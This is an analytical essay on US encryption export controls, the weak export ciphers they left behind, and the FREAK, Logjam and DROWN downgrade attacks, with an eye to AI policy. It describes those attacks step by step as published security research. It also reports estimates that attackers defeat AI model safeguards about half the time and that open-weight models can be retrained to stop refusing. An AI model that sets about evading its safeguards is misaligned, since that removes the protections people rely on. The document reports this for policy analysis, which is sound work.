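# Did Restricting Cryptography Hurt Defenders More Than Attackers, and What Follows for AI?

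## What was restricted, and how harm can be judged

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. For about fifty years after the Second World War, the United States government treated strong encryption as a military good and limited its export. In the 1990s it also promoted key escrow, in which a third party would hold copies of users' keys so that authorities with legal permission could decrypt their data. Critics say these policies weakened the banks, companies and ordinary computer users who needed protection, and barely affected the foreign governments and criminals they targeted. People now make the same argument about limits on hacking software, AI models and the chips that train them. Testing this argument requires knowing what the rules covered and deciding what counts as harm.

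### Keys and ciphers

A cipher is a procedure for scrambling data. A key is the secret number that determines how the cipher scrambles a message, so two people who use the same cipher with different keys cannot read each other's encrypted messages. Careful designers assume that an eavesdropper knows the cipher, and they make secrecy depend only on the key.

In shared-key encryption, the sender and receiver hold the same key. This method is fast, but the two must agree on the key before they can talk safely, which is a problem for a shopper and a website that have never dealt with each other. Public-key encryption, which academic researchers published in the 1970s, removes that step. Each user has a pair of related keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can scramble a message with the published key, but only the private key can unscramble it.

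Most systems combine public-key and shared-key encryption. The public-key system manages the keys and the shared-key cipher encrypts the data (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996, *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*). A web browser can make up a fresh shared key, send it to a website encrypted with the site's public key, and then encrypt everything else with the shared key. An eavesdropper who breaks either key can read the traffic. A government that wants to be able to read what exported products encrypt can therefore limit the strength of either key, and the United States limited both.

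### The arithmetic of key length

Key length is the number of bits in a key. Each bit is either 0 or 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. An eavesdropper with no better method can try them one by one. At a million keys a second, trying them all takes about 12.7 days, and finding the right key takes half that on average.

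That speed is realistic for the period. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a 40-bit key on a single $83,000 graphics computer that tried more than 830,000 keys a second, according to *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a National Research Council study of cryptography policy requested by Congress. The search can also be split among machines, so a hundred computers need a hundredth of the time.

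A 56-bit key takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as long to find as a 40-bit key. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher the US government adopted in 1977 for its own sensitive but unclassified data, used 56-bit keys.

| Key length | Possible keys | Full search at 1 million keys a second | Full search at 1 trillion keys a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12.7 days | 1.1 seconds |
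| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2,283 years | 20 hours |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585,000 years | 7 months |
| 75 bits | 3.8 × 10²² | 1.2 billion years | 1,200 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ years | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ years |

This kind of search cannot feasibly find a 128-bit key. Even at a trillion keys a second, trying every possible key would take nearly 800 million times the age of the universe.

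These times assume a sound cipher, since a design flaw can let an eavesdropper break it faster. Public keys need many more bits for the same strength, because their mathematical structure lets an eavesdropper find the key without trying every value. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, equate a 64-bit shared key with a public key of roughly 650 bits.

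How weak a 40-bit key was in practice depended on who was trying to break it. Garfinkel reported in *NSA allows encryption* (1992) that breaking one message would take a year on a computer running 100 million instructions a second, and quoted a software director at the computer maker NeXT who thought a few hundred of the company's workstations could do it in a day. Diffie and Landau estimated that it took about a month on a personal computer in 1992. The estimates differ about twelvefold, but by any of them an engineer who could use an office's computers at night could have done it. Blaze and colleagues, hired by the Business Software Alliance, a trade body, asked what key length businesses needed. Their answer, quoted in IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996), was at least 75 bits immediately and at least 90 for new systems meant to protect data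 for twenty years. Finding a 75-bit key takes 34 billion times as much work as finding a 40-bit one.

### The US export rules, from the munitions list to 2000

US law had two systems for controlling exports. The State Department ran the munitions list, which covered military goods, and the Commerce Department ran a list of "dual-use" goods with both civilian and military uses. Encryption went on the munitions list because, after the war, almost all its buyers were military. A munitions exporter needed a licence naming the product and the customer, and officials could refuse it without considering whether the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere. No court could review a decision to put an item on the list, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. For dual-use goods, the law required officials to consider foreign availability, meaning whether the buyer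 could get an equivalent product from a source the control did not reach.

The rules loosened in four steps. Reason's *Code Words* (1992) reports that on 17 July 1992 the Bush administration and the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, agreed on easier export for mass-market software that used RSA Data Security's RC2 or RC4 cipher. The cipher's key could have at most 40 bits, and the public key used to encrypt that key at most 512. On 15 November 1996 President Clinton ordered the transfer of export control over commercial encryption to the Commerce Department. For the next two years companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", a new name for key escrow, which was unpopular. On 16 September 1998 the White House announced in *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998) that it was dropping that condition for 56-bit products. It also opened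 exports of any strength to foreign subsidiaries of US firms and, in 45 countries, to insurers, health organisations and online merchants. On 14 January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed exports of any key length to non-government customers, and of retail products to governments as well. Seven states that Washington accused of supporting terrorism stayed under embargo.

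The National Research Council's committee looked for an analytical basis for the 40-bit limit, found none, and concluded that it was probably a political compromise. Banks could already buy encryption of any strength for money transactions, and US-controlled firms abroad could generally get licences for something stronger than 40 bits, so the people limited to 40 bits were mostly ordinary buyers of mass-market software.

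The 1996 transfer of encryption to the civilian list also changed less than it seemed to, because it left out that list's main check on pointless controls, the foreign-availability test. In *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, Clinton (1996) declared that exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and exempted encryption from the test. He added that officials could not discuss the facts about foreign supply in public or in court without exposing classified information. The Commerce Secretary could still consider foreign supply in a particular case but had no duty to act on it.

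### Defenders, attackers and intended targets

Most weapons hurt someone other than their owner, but encryption protects its owner, which makes the usual talk of "attackers" confusing. A defender is a person or organisation protecting its own data, messages or systems, such as a hospital with patient records. An attacker is anyone, including criminals and states, trying to read or break into what a defender protects. The intended target of a control is the party it is meant to deny something to.

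The intended targets of encryption controls were users of a protective tool. A smuggler who encrypts his phone calls is protecting them as a bank protects a payment, perhaps with the same product, and the officials who want to listen to him are in the position of the attacker. An attacker in the everyday sense, such as a thief collecting card numbers from network traffic, stood to gain from export limits because they left him weaker encryption to break. The claim that the controls hurt defenders more than attackers therefore means both that defenders lost protection, to the benefit of thieves and spies, and that the intended targets lost little.

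Officials tried to avoid the problem by setting a limit on strength, much as a government might license small arms and ban artillery. This could not work because, as Diffie and Landau point out, a system good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is indistinguishable from one good enough for a top-secret message.

Whether the controls worked also depends on their target, and the official account of that target shifted. In the National Research Council's account, the ultimate goal was to keep strong encryption from potential targets of signals intelligence, the interception of other people's communications. A White House (1996) memorandum stressed international criminal organisations, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption*, its official account of the policy in 1998, named terrorists and drug smugglers. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, say that most US interception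 was aimed at other countries, many of them friendly, and that officials began to talk about crime because spying on friends is hard to defend in open debate. Whether or not that was the motive, the target matters because a rule could fail completely against a foreign ministry with its own code-makers and still work against a careless gang.

### Defender cost, denial effect and the world without the control

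A control can be judged by two measures. Defender harm is the protection or capability lost by people the control was not aimed at. Denial effect is what the intended target could not get or use because of the control. Both compare what happened with a counterfactual that nobody observed, in which the control did not exist. Either measure can go from large to zero depending on what people would have used without the control.

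How much the restrictions harmed defenders depends on what they would have used otherwise. Someone who used a 40-bit product but would otherwise have used a 128-bit one lost a great deal of protection, while someone who would have sent everything unencrypted anyway lost none. Real cases fall in between. A National Research Council committee heard that intruders had broken into a multinational's customer support office in China and apparently copied paper documents and computer files. The committee judged that file encryption would have reduced the damage, and that export rules had hampered its use there because a Chinese company owned the site. The rules therefore contributed to the loss of the computer files, but not of the paper documents, which encryption could not have protected.

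Likewise, an export control has a denial effect only on a target that wants encryption, would have used the American product, and has no good substitute. A major power that builds its own ciphers loses nothing when American companies cannot sell to it, and neither does a target that never thinks to encrypt. Delay also counts as denial, so a rule that kept a target on weak products for five years had an effect even if the target caught up in the sixth. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would lose access in the long run, and the committee thought the two main purposes of the rules were to slow the spread of strong encryption and to let the government watch and influence what companies built.

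Whether an agency could break one message is also too narrow a test. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. Diffie and Landau argue that even 40-bit encryption would have been a formidable barrier to that sorting if a few percent of the world's traffic had used it. On this view, the agencies gained most from people who did not encrypt at all.

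Supporters of the controls cited the fact that much of the traffic intelligence agencies intercepted around the world was unencrypted as evidence that the controls worked. The committee replied that few people in the United States used encryption either, although no law stopped them, so indifference might explain both. This is a good objection, but the controls may also have reduced use in the United States. American software companies made about half their sales abroad and often found it cheaper to ship one exportable version everywhere, so the export rules weakened products at home as well. The committee thought the most probable explanation was a mixture of indifference and regulation, but it could not say how much each contributed.

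Licence statistics do not show whether the controls hurt defenders more than attackers. In the 1998 fiscal year the Bureau of Export Administration received 1,753 applications for encryption exports. It approved 1,575 of them, worth about $2 billion, denied 13, worth about $2 million, and returned the rest without action. These figures leave out every product that a company weakened in advance or never built because it expected trouble, so the small number of denials does not show that the controls had little effect. The Bureau also reported that the control had achieved its purpose, which it defined as restricting exports that would be contrary to US interests. By that standard any enforced export control succeeds, regardless of what encryption its targets go on to use.

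Harm to defenders also tends to be more visible in the public evidence, because researchers break weak products and publish the results. If an agency read a message because its target had bought a 40-bit product, the record of that success is probably still classified. The scarcity of public examples is therefore weak evidence that the controls never denied targets strong encryption. The National Research Council's committee is a useful check, since 13 of its 16 members held security clearances. It found that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption worldwide, but still recommended loosening them.

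### The terms needed for AI

The same two measures apply to AI, though governments and companies can restrict different things. A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained system, and whoever has them can run and alter it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A served model stays on the computers of its developer or a cloud provider, and customers use it over the internet, so the provider can refuse a request or close an account. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international scientific review, lists growth in compute among the main drivers of recent progress.

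Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a hosted model from helping with dangerous requests, but they are imperfect. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimated that sophisticated attackers get past them about half the time when given ten attempts. It also estimated that open-weight models lag the leading closed ones by less than a year. Safeguards are weaker still on open-weight models, because users can run the model where no provider is watching and retrain it to stop refusing requests.

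A cipher only shields its user, but an AI model that finds software flaws can help defenders repair them or attackers exploit them. A government that restricts such a model may therefore be trying to stop attackers in the ordinary sense, who were never the target of the encryption rules.

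## Export versions of web browsers and office software, 1992 to 2000

Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, shipped two editions to stay within the 1992 export limits of 40 bits for shared keys and 512 bits for public keys. The domestic edition used 128-bit keys and the export edition used 40-bit keys.

### The export browser

Browsers and websites encrypted their traffic with Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), a protocol that Netscape designed. To open a connection, the browser listed the ciphers it supported, the server chose one, and the two sides agreed on a fresh key. Export browsers listed only weak ciphers. The most common one still used a 128-bit key, but the browser sent 88 of the bits unencrypted, so an eavesdropper had to find only the other 40. The 88 public bits changed with each session, so an eavesdropper could not reuse one precomputed table of all the 40-bit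 keys and had to search again each time.

The 512-bit limit did not apply to every key. *Fortify for Netscape* (McKay, 1997), the notes to a free program that gave export browsers full-strength encryption, points out that the export edition accepted 1,024-bit keys from websites. That is true of the permanent key that a website uses to prove its identity. But under version 3 of SSL, a server with a long permanent key sent export browsers a temporary 512-bit key, signed with the permanent one, and the browser used the temporary key to protect the session's secret. An eavesdropper could attack either the 40-bit key or the 512-bit one.

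Banks could get around the limit because the government made an exception for financial transactions. Netscape and Microsoft built strong ciphers into their export browsers but enabled them only for sites with a special certificate, a document in which an approved company vouches for a website's identity. The browser first offered only weak ciphers, then recognised the bank's certificate and negotiated again with strong ones. Microsoft called this Server-Gated Cryptography, and Netscape called it International Step-Up. Browsers accepted such certificates from only a few sellers, who could charge a premium. The scheme also caused faults. According to Microsoft's *Netscape Users Cannot Access Web Pages with 128-Bit Certificate Authentication*, a site could lose visitors with 40-bit Netscape browsers after it upgraded.

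A foreign customer could therefore have a strong connection to a bank and a weak one to a small shop. McKay's program could remove the difference, but only for people who knew their browser was weak and looked for a fix.

### Lotus Notes

Lotus took another approach with Notes, an email and document-sharing program for offices. From 1996 its foreign edition used 64-bit keys, but each message also carried 24 of those bits, encrypted so that only the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, could recover them. The NSA then had to find only the other 40 bits, while anyone else had to find all 64, which meant 16.8 million times as many keys to try.

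This protected foreign offices from thieves and other governments much better than a plain 40-bit product did, but it protected them no better from the NSA. Anyone who stole the agency's private key could also have reduced every foreign customer's protection to 40 bits.

### How quickly the keys fell

In July 1995 Hal Finney, a programmer on a mailing list of privacy campaigners called the cypherpunks, posted a recorded session from an export Netscape browser and challenged readers to decrypt it. Two groups did so in August, about two hours apart. *SSL challenge -- broken*, by Damien Doligez of the French computing institute INRIA, reports that his search took eight days on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, and covered a little over half the possible keys. Netscape replied that breaking one session took $10,000 of computing time. Doligez disputed the figure, and an MIT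 student who broke a 40-bit key on a graphics computer in January 1996 put his cost at $584.

RSA Data Security, which sold the RC2 and RC4 ciphers, ran its own contests from 1997. Its newer cipher, RC5, allowed many key lengths, so the contests could compare them. The times below come from Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*.

| Contest set | Key | Machines | Time | Average keys a second |
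|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1995 | 40-bit RC4 (Netscape) | about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days | 850,000 |
| August 1995 | 40-bit RC4 (Netscape) | computers of about 200 volunteers | 32 hours | 4.5 million |
| January 1997 | 40-bit RC5 | about 250 workstations at Berkeley | 3.5 hours | 28 million |
| January 1997 | 48-bit RC5 | up to 5,000 | 13 days | 144 million |
| January 1997 | 56-bit RC5 | tens of thousands | 250 to 270 days | 1.5 billion |
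| January 1997 | 56-bit DES | up to 14,000 in a day | about 90 days | 4.8 billion |
| January 1998 | 56-bit DES | a volunteer network | 39 days | 19 billion |
| July 1998 | 56-bit DES | one purpose-built machine | 56 hours | 89 billion |
| January 1999 | 56-bit DES | the same machine plus volunteers | 22 hours | 199 billion |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built the July 1998 machine for less than $250,000. The machine found the key after a quarter of the search, which was somewhat lucky. Trying every 56-bit key would have taken just over nine days. In September 1998 the White House dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit exports.

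At the same speed, trying every 40-bit key would take 12 seconds, and trying every 64-bit key would take about six and a half years. By October 2001, the volunteers attacking RSA's 64-bit RC5 key had spent 1,470 days on it and tried 60% of the possibilities without finding it. Foreign Notes users were therefore fairly safe from everyone except the NSA.

The 512-bit public keys lasted a little longer. On 22 August 1999 a team from six countries, led by Herman te Riele of the Dutch research institute CWI, factored a 512-bit number, the step that reveals the private key. According to Clayton, this took 2.2 months of preparation and 5.2 months of work on 292 computers, with a Cray supercomputer for the last stage. A 40-bit key opened one session, but anyone who broke a website's permanent key could read past and future sessions that relied on it and impersonate the site.

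In September 1995 Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, at Berkeley, showed that Netscape's browser chose its random numbers predictably. They could recover a session key in a few hours at most on one workstation. Longer keys would not have fixed this flaw, which also affected the 128-bit edition.

### Who was left with weak encryption

Surveys of web servers are the best evidence of how many defenders the rules affected. The British web-survey company Netcraft reports in *Most sites ready for SSL progress* that in January 2000, when Washington removed most of the limits, more than 40% of encrypting sites outside the United States offered only weak ciphers. Eric Murray, a Californian security consultant, tested 8,081 servers that year. He rated 31.5% of them weak, according to Livingston's *Beware of Web servers' weak security standards* (2000), but that rating also covered expired certificates,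 which are unrelated to export rules. In the abstract of a later talk, *Changes In Deployment Of Cryptography, And Possible Causes* (2001), Murray put the share of servers with only export-level keys and ciphers at about 25%.

These figures are hard to reconcile with a claim in CWI's *Security of E-commerce threatened by 512-bit number factorization* (1999) that 95% of the keys protecting online commerce were 512 bits long. Murray (2002), in *1024-bit RSA keys in danger of compromise*, found permanent keys of 512 bits or fewer on 25% of servers in June 2000 and 17% a year later. Temporary keys may explain part of the gap, since a server with a 1,024-bit permanent key could still use a 512-bit temporary key with an export browser. For permanent keys alone, 95% is almost certainly too high.

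Comparing countries helps separate the effect of the export rules from neglect. A March 2002 survey in Netcraft's *Crypto regulations cast long shadow* found short public keys on 15.1% of encrypting sites in the United States, 26.5% in Britain, 31.9% in Spain and 41.1% in France. American sites could always use strong keys at home, so their 15% roughly measures neglect, and Britain's extra 11 points roughly measure the remaining effect of the rules two years after they ended. France is a poor test because it had its own restrictions on encryption.

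The export rules may also have lowered the American baseline. *Re: Fortify* (1998), a mailing-list message, quotes a Netscape notice telling Americans and Canadians to complete an eligibility declaration before downloading the browser with strong encryption always on. Anyone, American or foreign, could download the export edition without one. Computerworld New Zealand's *Netscape offers added security browser* notes that users who wanted to go from 56 to 128 bits had to download a whole new browser until Netscape released a patch for one 1999 version. Many American users ended up with the weak edition. Egghead, an American online retailer, told Livingston in September 2000 that it still used 40-bit encryption and planned to move to 128.

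Murray said in Linux Today's *Weak Security Found in Many Web Servers* that after the law changed in January 2000 there was no reason to support only 40-bit ciphers. Many owners probably did not know their servers' encryption was weak, and customers had no cause to complain because the browser showed the same padlock for 40-bit and 128-bit connections. Servers that offered strong ciphers often accepted weak ones too. A slide from Murray's talk, *SSLv3 Export Ciphersuites*, shows that 99% of servers using SSL version 3 accepted 40-bit RC4 in 2000 and 79% did in 2001. In 2015, researchers developed working attacks that exploited leftover weak options like these.

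The industry's preferred measure of harm was lost sales. The Computer Systems Policy Project, a lobbying group of American computer-company chief executives, estimated in January 1996 that the controls could put $30 billion to $60 billion a year of computer sales at risk by 2000. The estimate was so large because it included the hardware and software that foreign customers might buy elsewhere along with their encryption, and the group represented companies that wanted the controls removed. The National Research Council's committee thought the cost was very hard to estimate and suggested it was at least a few hundred million dollars a year. Even an accurate figure would measure harm to sellers rather than to defenders, since a foreign company that gave up on an American product and bought a stronger local one lost no protection.

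### South Korea's banking plug-ins

South Korea went further than any other country in replacing the export browser's encryption. In 1998 a government agency developed SEED, a cipher with 128-bit keys, and in 1999 the government launched an online banking system that used SEED together with official digital certificates. Each customer held a private key and signed transactions with it. Browsers could not run SEED or make the signatures, so the banks had customers install plug-ins built on ActiveX, Microsoft's technology for running Windows programs from a web page. ActiveX tied customers to Internet Explorer, a harm that does not show up in server surveys. Twenty banks had adopted the system by the end of 2000, and ten years later more than 90% of Korean web use still went through Internet Explorer.

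Kim, Huh and Anderson (2011) concluded in *On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea*, first released in March 2010, that the system offered "at best a modest improvement" in security. Its weakest point was the customer's computer. In a government survey of 849 people, 98.2% kept the private key on a hard disk or a removable device such as a USB stick, protected only by a password, and about 63% used the same or a similar password elsewhere. Malware that recorded keystrokes could capture the password, unlock the key and sign transfers. Two hackers stole 450 million won (about $386,000) from 86 accounts this way.

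The banks also required antivirus software, a firewall and a program that encrypted keystrokes. The firewall ran only during banking sessions, so malware could wait for the customer to log off before sending the data it had collected. The banks' protocols were secret, whereas outside researchers had spent years testing SSL and finding its faults.

Kim and colleagues also surveyed users. Of 80 people who had banked online both in Korea and abroad, 56 preferred the foreign service. Of the 24 who preferred the Korean one, 14 said their main reason was that it felt more secure. The respondents were volunteers, and a follow-up survey suggested that people with foreign experience were younger and better educated than most customers, so the results are weak evidence of Korean opinion in general. The technical criticisms do not depend on the survey.

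The legal duty to install the software lasted until 2015, and the official certificate system ended on 10 December 2020, according to Korea's financial regulator, the FSC (2020). The banks kept requiring similar programs under their own policies. In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Yun, Jeong and colleagues surveyed 400 people and found that 97% of those who banked online had installed such programs. They also found 19 vulnerabilities, including one that let an attacker use the anti-keylogging software to steal keystrokes. North Korean hackers exploited such programs in 2023 and compromised 61 institutions. In July 2026, The Hacker News described another state-sponsored campaign against such programs in *Hackers Exploit AnySign4PC via Hacked Korean Sites to Install Backdoors Without Prompts*.

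How far the US export rules caused this system is open to dispute. Kim and colleagues call it a by-product of the restrictions, because browsers sold abroad had 40-bit or later 56-bit keys. Yun and colleagues say SEED was meant to protect Korean industry and promote research. The signature requirement would have needed extra software at any key length, and the duty to install a firewall came only in 2006, after a hacker robbed a bank customer. British banks, whose customers started with the same export browsers, relied on SSL. The US rules gave Korea a good reason to write its own cipher and probably helped to bring in the first plug-ins, but Korean regulators and banks kept the system for fifteen years after the US lifted the limits.

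### Thefts, unencrypted traffic and online shopping

Few thefts by breaking 40-bit keys are documented, partly because of the price. At $584 a session, a thief might have paid more to read a card number than he could charge to it, while breaking into the shop's server could have yielded the whole customer list. Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who sued the government over the export rules in the 1990s, recalls that flaws that let intruders into servers were very easy to find then. The lack of documented cases is weaker evidence that governments rarely broke keys, because they keep such successes secret.

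Most web traffic was unencrypted, so the export limits did not make it less secure. A site that wanted SSL had to buy a certificate and use processor time on encryption, and a patent covered the RSA public-key method in the United States until 2000. These obstacles applied at any key length. According to Bernstein, connections to Facebook were still unencrypted in 2010, when it had half a billion users and the export limits had been gone for ten years.

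Bernstein made these points in October 2024 on his blog, cr.yp.to, in reply to a talk by Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. Whittaker (2024), in *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, calls the end of the controls an important win but argues that its legacy was "to trade privacy for encryption". In her account, online commerce needed confidential payments. In 1997 the Clinton administration endorsed advertising as the way to fund online commerce and did not limit the data companies could collect. Companies then used strong encryption to secure payments and customer databases but left ordinary email readable, and the government could ask them for the data they had gathered. She says the growth of that commerce "would not have been possible" without strong encryption.

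Bernstein answers with Amazon's revenue, which rose from $15.75 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999, while the controls were in force. He adds that credit agencies and marketing firms were already building dossiers on people in the 1960s. He is right about the cause. Amazon's American customers could use browsers with strong encryption, but many did not, and weak encryption did not stop them from shopping. Whittaker's other point still holds, because encrypting a connection does not protect a customer from the company at the other end.

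The Amazon figures also count against the strongest version of the case that Bernstein and others made in the 1990s. If online shopping grew a hundredfold in three years while weak keys were widely used, the keys probably caused shoppers little direct loss. Bernstein still holds that the controls contributed to attacks. The danger was greatest for people whose traffic was stored by an eavesdropper, because faster machines could break it later. A session recorded in 1995 took eight days to break at the time, but a machine as fast as the one built in 1998 could have broken it in seconds.

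## Weak ciphers left in web servers, phones and police radios

The US government lifted most of its export limits on encryption in January 2000, but the weak ciphers stayed in web software and in the standards behind it. SSL 2 (1995), SSL 3 (1996) and their 1999 replacement, Transport Layer Security (TLS), all included these export ciphers. Later versions of TLS dropped them, but servers and browsers often kept supporting the old versions too. According to *FREAK Attack* (2015), a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, the export mode survived because some software still depended on it. Between March 2015 and March 2016, researchers published three attacks that used the leftover ciphers against modern connections.

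### Downgrade attacks

Anyone on the network can read the negotiation that opens an encrypted web (HTTPS) connection. Once the browser and server have chosen a cipher and set up a key, each uses the key to compute a check value from all the messages so far and sends it to the other. If someone altered the browser's list of ciphers on the way, the check values do not match and the connection fails.

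The check values are meant to stop a downgrade attack, in which someone tricks two computers into using weaker encryption than the best they both support. The attacker must be positioned between the two computers, as an internet provider or the operator of a café's wireless network is. He can replace the strong ciphers on the browser's list with weak ones, but to escape detection he must work out the key and forge the check values before the browser times out. He may be able to do this with an export key, but not with a strong one.

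By 2015 the main browsers no longer offered or accepted export ciphers, so the weak options on servers seemed harmless.

### FREAK

FREAK, short for "Factoring attack on RSA-EXPORT Keys", became public on 3 March 2015. It exploits the temporary 512-bit key that servers with longer permanent keys once sent to export browsers. Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017), in *A Messy State of the Union*, found the flaw by sending messages to popular TLS programs in the wrong order and checking which messages they accepted.

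The attack starts when a browser asks for ordinary RSA encryption. The attacker intercepts the request and asks the server for export RSA instead. The server replies with its temporary 512-bit key, signed with its permanent key, and the attacker passes the reply on. The browser should end the connection because it never asked for a temporary key, but a bug made several widely used programs, including OpenSSL and the TLS software of Apple and Microsoft, accept the short key and use it in place of the permanent one. If the attacker has already broken the short key, he can read the session's secret, forge the check values and impersonate the site.

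Breaking a 512-bit RSA key took researchers more than seven months in 1999. In 2015 it took about seven hours and $104 of rented time on Amazon's computers (Edge, 2015, *The FREAK crypto downgrade attack*). Seven hours is too long for a browser to wait, but many servers made one temporary key when they started and reused it until the next restart. An attacker could fetch that key, break it and then impersonate the site for days.

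The bug affected most mobile and desktop browsers. David Adrian, a University of Michigan graduate student, measured the effects of all three attacks and presented results from a public test page in his 2016 talk *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*. In the days after the disclosure, 18% of the page's 1.2 million loads came from vulnerable software. People who visit a test page are not a random sample, and browser makers were already releasing fixes. About 7% of the vulnerable visits came from Firefox, which did not have the bug. Adrian thought the cause was probably antivirus software that intercepts encrypted traffic to scan it, and he confirmed this behaviour in one such program, Avast.

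The National Security Agency's public website was also vulnerable. Researchers broke its export key for about $100, which let them insert their own content into the site, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015). The attack did not give them access to the agency's network, and the site held no secrets. The agency had pressed for weak encryption in exports, and its own website was still using it fifteen years later.

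### Logjam

Logjam, published two months after FREAK, attacks a different way of setting up a key, called Diffie-Hellman key exchange. The browser and server openly agree on a large prime *p* and a smaller number *g*. The browser picks a secret *a* and sends the remainder when *gᵃ* is divided by *p*. The server picks a secret *b* and sends the remainder of *gᵇ*. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and takes the remainder again. Both get the remainder of *gᵃᵇ*, which becomes the basis of the key. An eavesdropper sees *p*, *g* and the two remainders sent, and has to work out *a* or *b* from them. The export rules limited *p* to 512 bits.

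The best known method of finding *a* or *b* has a long stage that depends only on *p* and a short stage that depends on the particular connection. Someone who completes the long stage for one prime can break any connection that uses it. Many servers shared a prime, because good primes take effort to generate and most server software came with one built in. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues found in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015) that 82% of the popular sites that allowed export Diffie-Hellman used a single prime from the Apache web server. Another 10% used a prime from mod_ssl, an Apache add-on, and the remaining 8% used 463 other primes.

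The team spent a week running the long stage for each of the two common primes, after which breaking a single connection took about 70 seconds. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian and colleagues, 2019), the team's updated paper, puts the long stage at about two days with newer software and machines. Two weeks of computing covered 92% of the popular sites open to Logjam for as long as they kept those primes, whereas a FREAK attacker had to break a new key for each server and another each time the server restarted.

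To attack a modern browser, the attacker changes the browser's request from ordinary to export Diffie-Hellman. The server sends back a signed message containing a 512-bit prime and its half of the exchange. The signature does not cover the name of the chosen cipher, so the browser treats the message as part of an ordinary exchange with a short prime. The flaw was in the protocol itself, and a browser could protect its user only by refusing short primes. Most browsers accepted 512-bit primes, and Safari accepted primes as short as 16 bits.

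The attacker also has to keep the browser waiting for about a minute. Firefox would wait indefinitely if he kept sending it warning messages. Some servers made the delay unnecessary by reusing their secret number, so an attacker could break one connection and use the result on later ones. Microsoft's software reused its number for two hours.

### DROWN

The DROWN attack, published on 1 March 2016, works even when the victim's browser has no bug and makes a strong connection. It relies on SSL version 2, which Netscape replaced after a year because of serious flaws. According to CIO's *New TLS decryption attack affects one in three servers*, administrators left the old version switched on because modern browsers would not use it. Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016) found in *DROWN* that 17% of all HTTPS servers still supported SSL version 2.

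The attacker records ordinary traffic and then gets an SSL 2 server that holds the same private key to help him decrypt it:

1. He records about 1,000 connections in which the browser sent the session's secret encrypted with the server's RSA key.
2. He alters one of these encrypted secrets mathematically and sends it to the SSL 2 server as if it were the key for a new connection with a 40-bit export cipher.
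3. The server decrypts the message and immediately answers with text encrypted under the resulting key. If the decrypted message has the wrong format, the server uses a random key instead, which is a defence against an older attack.
4. The attacker sends the same message again. He tries all the 40-bit keys until one fits the first answer and then checks it against the second. If it fits both, the format was right and he has learned five bytes of the decrypted message. If it does not, he alters the message and starts again.
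5. Each success narrows the possible values of the original secret until only one is left.

The attack takes about 40,000 connections to the server and 2⁵⁰ key trials, as much work as trying every 40-bit key about a thousand times. Aviram and colleagues did it in under eight hours for $440 on Amazon's computers. In their slides for USENIX, a computing conference, they estimated that a simple version on ordinary processors would have cost $21,000 and taken 114 days. The attacker recovers only about one in 1,000 recorded connections, but one is enough if it contains a password.

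A bug in versions of OpenSSL released between 1998 and early 2015 allowed a much faster attack. The attack took less than a minute on one computer and let the attacker impersonate a site while the victim was connecting.

OpenSSL servers would use export ciphers under SSL 2 when a client requested them, even if the administrator had disabled those ciphers. Even a web server without SSL 2 was exposed if an email server with the same key still supported it. Reusing keys this way raised the proportion of vulnerable HTTPS servers from 17% to 33%.

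### How many sites were exposed

Published figures for the same attack differ because they cover different sets of servers or sites. "All servers" includes neglected machines and devices whose certificates no browser accepts. "Trusted servers" have certificates that browsers accept without a warning. For Logjam and DROWN, "popular sites" are the HTTPS sites among the million most visited domains.

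| Attack | All servers | Trusted servers | Popular sites | Attacker's cost or time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK, March 2015 | over 25% | 36.7% | about 12% | about $100 and 7 hours for each server key |
| Logjam, March 2015 | no figure | 3.4% | 8.4% | a week for each prime, then about 70 seconds for each connection |
| DROWN, early 2016 | 33% | 22% | 25% | $440 and under 8 hours to decrypt one connection in 1,000 |

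The FREAK figures count servers that still offered export RSA. A visitor was at risk only if the browser also had the bug. The figures for all servers come from Beurdouche and colleagues, those for trusted servers from Adrian, and those for popular sites from Princeton CITP.

Operators fixed FREAK much faster than DROWN. Adrian's scans show that 36.7% of trusted servers supported export RSA on the day FREAK became public, 6.5% a week later and 1.8% after a year. Edge notes that many of the affected machines belonged to content delivery networks, companies that serve copies of other firms' websites, so a few large operators probably account for much of the early drop. Twenty-five days after DROWN was published, 28% of all servers and 16% of trusted ones were still vulnerable to it.

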